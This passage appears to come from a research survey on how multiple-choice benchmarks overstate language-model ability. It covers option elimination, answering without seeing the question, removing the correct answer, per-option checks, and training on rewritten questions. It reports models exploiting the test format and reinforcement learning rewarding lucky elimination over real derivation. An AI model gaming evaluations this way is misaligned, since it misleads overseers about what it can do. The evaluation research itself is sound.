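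In only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, the explanation was that it worked out a slightly wrong answer and took the nearest option, for example calculating 798 and picking 800. The rest presumably involved other uses of the options, such as trying each one in an equation.

Strict grading may account for part of the gap. The program that compared free-text answers with the key could match equivalent numbers and formulas, but it would tend to reject a right answer in different words. The gap also isn't universal, since removing the options helped the reasoning models in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*.

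When models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were still a good indicator of their free-text performance. The study could cleanly separate reasoning from choosing an option only for models that can answer without reasoning, because reasoning models start reasoning again when they see the options.

Per-option checks can completely miss this kind of dependence. Suppose a model can't solve an equation but can test whether a given number satisfies it. It will pick the right option, then accept that option and reject the others when asked about each one, using sound arithmetic each time. Only a question without options would show that it can't solve the equation. But a free-text answer doesn't show which wrong answers the model would have believed.

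According to the plain-language summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. A model that accepts C on the box question may therefore have made a mistake other than the converse error, so a tester should read its reasoning before diagnosing the error.

### Options without a question

Hiding the question is a more extreme test, because a model that still beats chance must be getting information from the options. In the reasoning-trace study described earlier, Balepur and colleagues gave twelve models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. All the models scored well above chance on the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 model-benchmark pairs when the models could see the question, but in only 15 when they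 couldn't.

Some of the strategies were crude. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked.

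More often, the models used knowledge that the question was supposed to test. They recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false, or guessed the hidden question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model then picked the right option, and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without the question is therefore not always a flaw. The 83% is weaker support for this than it looks, because a model that has settled on the right option for some other reason will also find it easier to invent the matching question.

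Removing every question that one model can answer blind may still leave many that another model can. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, which left 8,128. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on this remaining set, below the 25% expected from chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

The options in that exam are complete legal statements, so a model that knows the law can often spot the one that sounds real. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't legal language. Ovcharov found no such leak in the four-option questions of the law benchmark LEXam, where options such as "i and iii" only refer to statements in the question.

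Per-option checks share this weakness. A model that recognises genuine legal language could accept the correct answer and reject every distractor without using the question. Pooling should expose this, because the pool contains the correct answers to several questions and they all sound like real law, so the model has to work out which one answers each question.

### Taking away the right answer

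A model that chooses an answer by comparing the options should still choose one when the correct option is removed, as GPT-4o often did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Later studies have used variations of that test.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above", except in questions where several options were partly right. The accuracy of 18 open models fell by 12.1 points on average. With four options, the correct answer is replaced in only a quarter of the questions, so if accuracy on the others had stayed the same, it would have had to fall by about 48 points on that quarter.

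*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with only two answer options, both wrong. On simple additions, GPT-4o objected 0% of the time in the standard condition, although it had answered all of them correctly when one option was right. But the prompt required it to "respond solely with A or B". A model that answers "A" under that instruction may still reject A when asked directly whether it is correct, so the result mostly measures instruction-following. Per-option checks avoid this problem because "no" is always an allowed answer.

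The test in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) is fairer to the models. Kim and Jung removed the correct answer from mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and deducted a point for each wrong choice. On questions that a model had solved in every earlier run, it still picked an invalid option 8.6% to 45.5% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

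These failures could occur even if the models rarely accept any particular distractor. Removing the key from a ten-option question leaves nine wrong options. If GPT-5 picked one exactly when it would have accepted at least one of them in a separate check, and its errors were independent, a wrong "yes" rate of about 1.2% per option would produce the 10.2%. Removing the key therefore makes rare errors show up more often, whereas a short series of separate checks could easily miss them. The separate checks are still needed to identify which option caused the error.

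The instructions also affected the results. When Kim and Jung mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

Distractor quality matters here as it does in pooling. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested decision models, which assign probabilities to the choices on a list. When every choice was drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. On a set of European Court of Human Rights cases, with each case's own distractors, they did so only 7% to 37% of the time.

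### Asking option by option when several are right

When the number of correct options is unknown, a model can't find the answer just by picking the best option. SATA-BENCH, described earlier, contains questions of this kind, and Xu and colleagues also used them to test two ways of asking about each option separately.

In the first version, three models were told to examine each option in turn before giving a single combined answer. The average share of answers with exactly the right options fell from 33.0% to 30.5%. The models had already been selecting too few options, and the instruction made them even more cautious.

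The second version asked seven small models a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The alternative showed all the options at once and selected every letter whose probability passed a threshold. Separate questions raised the share of answer sets that were exactly right for six of the seven models, in some cases by a lot (from 6.3% to 25.6% for Qwen2.5 14B). The exception was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 8.9% to 0.1%. It accepted 89.5% of the right options, but only 40.3% of the options it accepted were right, which looks like a severe bias toward answering yes.

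Comparing the options still had some value. One procedure repeatedly removed the most probable option from the list until "none of the above" was the most probable choice or the model's confidence reached a threshold. This did better than asking about each option separately for all seven models. It also needed about a third as many runs.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) estimates how much comparing options improves the accuracy of a decision model called Jev when only one option is right. When each option had its own yes-or-no question, adding as many as 128 options hardly changed the relative probabilities of "yes" for the original ones. However, taking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer only 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% when Jev chose from the list.

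### Rewriting questions without options

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) combine open questions and per-option checks in a system called ReVeL. A language model sorts multiple-choice questions by the kind of answer they need and rewrites them. If the answer is a number or a short phrase, the system removes the options and a program grades the reply. If the question needs a longer answer, a language model grades it. If the question makes no sense without its options, the system turns each option into a statement and asks for a true-or-false judgement on each.

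On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.2% on the original questions to 59.5% on the rewritten ones. On MMLU-Pro it fell from 84.6% to 67.6%. Those gaps are much smaller than the 30 to 40 points in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, though the studies used different models, questions and grading.

The true-or-false lists don't fully remove elimination, because the model sees all the statements together and can mark the best one true and the rest false. These lists make up 50.3% of the rewritten questions in the science benchmark EMMA and 12.6% to 19.9% in the other three benchmarks.

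Liu and colleagues also added five distractors to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that normally have no options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. Guessing at random on the questions it didn't know would have raised accuracy to only 57.5%. They see this as evidence that multiple choice overestimates ability, but some of the gain may reflect real knowledge. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and a model that does the same knows something about the answer.

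Recognizing the right answer without being able to produce it is less excusable when the question calls for a calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same problems with and without answer options. Accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower without options, even after correcting for guessing and accepting answers within 20% of the key. Removing questions with faulty answer keys raised scores by 6 to 18 points without options and by 2 to 6 points with them, which suggests that the models had often picked a faulty key from the list when their own calculations wouldn't have produced it.

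ReVeL's most important result is about training. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, on two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They trained one copy on multiple-choice questions and another on the rewritten versions. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Multiple choice | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
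| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | None added | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| | Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% |
| | Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None added | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| | Multiple choice | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| | Rewritten questions | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple choice raised multiple-choice scores by about four points but lowered scores on the rewritten questions. Training on the rewritten questions improved both scores. When a model is rewarded for picking the correct option, it gets the same reward for a lucky elimination as for a correct derivation. In one of the researchers' examples, a model rules out birth dates in June and July because they are "too close to the New Year" and still picks the right option.

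Some of the gain from training on rewritten questions probably comes from learning the answer format. The 3B model improved most on EMMA, from 5.7% to 18.6%, and half of the rewritten questions in that benchmark require a list of true-or-false judgements. Format can't as easily explain why the 7B model did worse on the rewritten questions after multiple-choice training than with no extra training.

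Other researchers think multiple choice can still be useful for training if the distractors (the wrong options) are good enough. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) keeps the format and repeatedly revises the distractors until guessing and easy elimination no longer work. Per-option checks could help with those revisions, since a model probably learns nothing from a distractor it rejects in every check.
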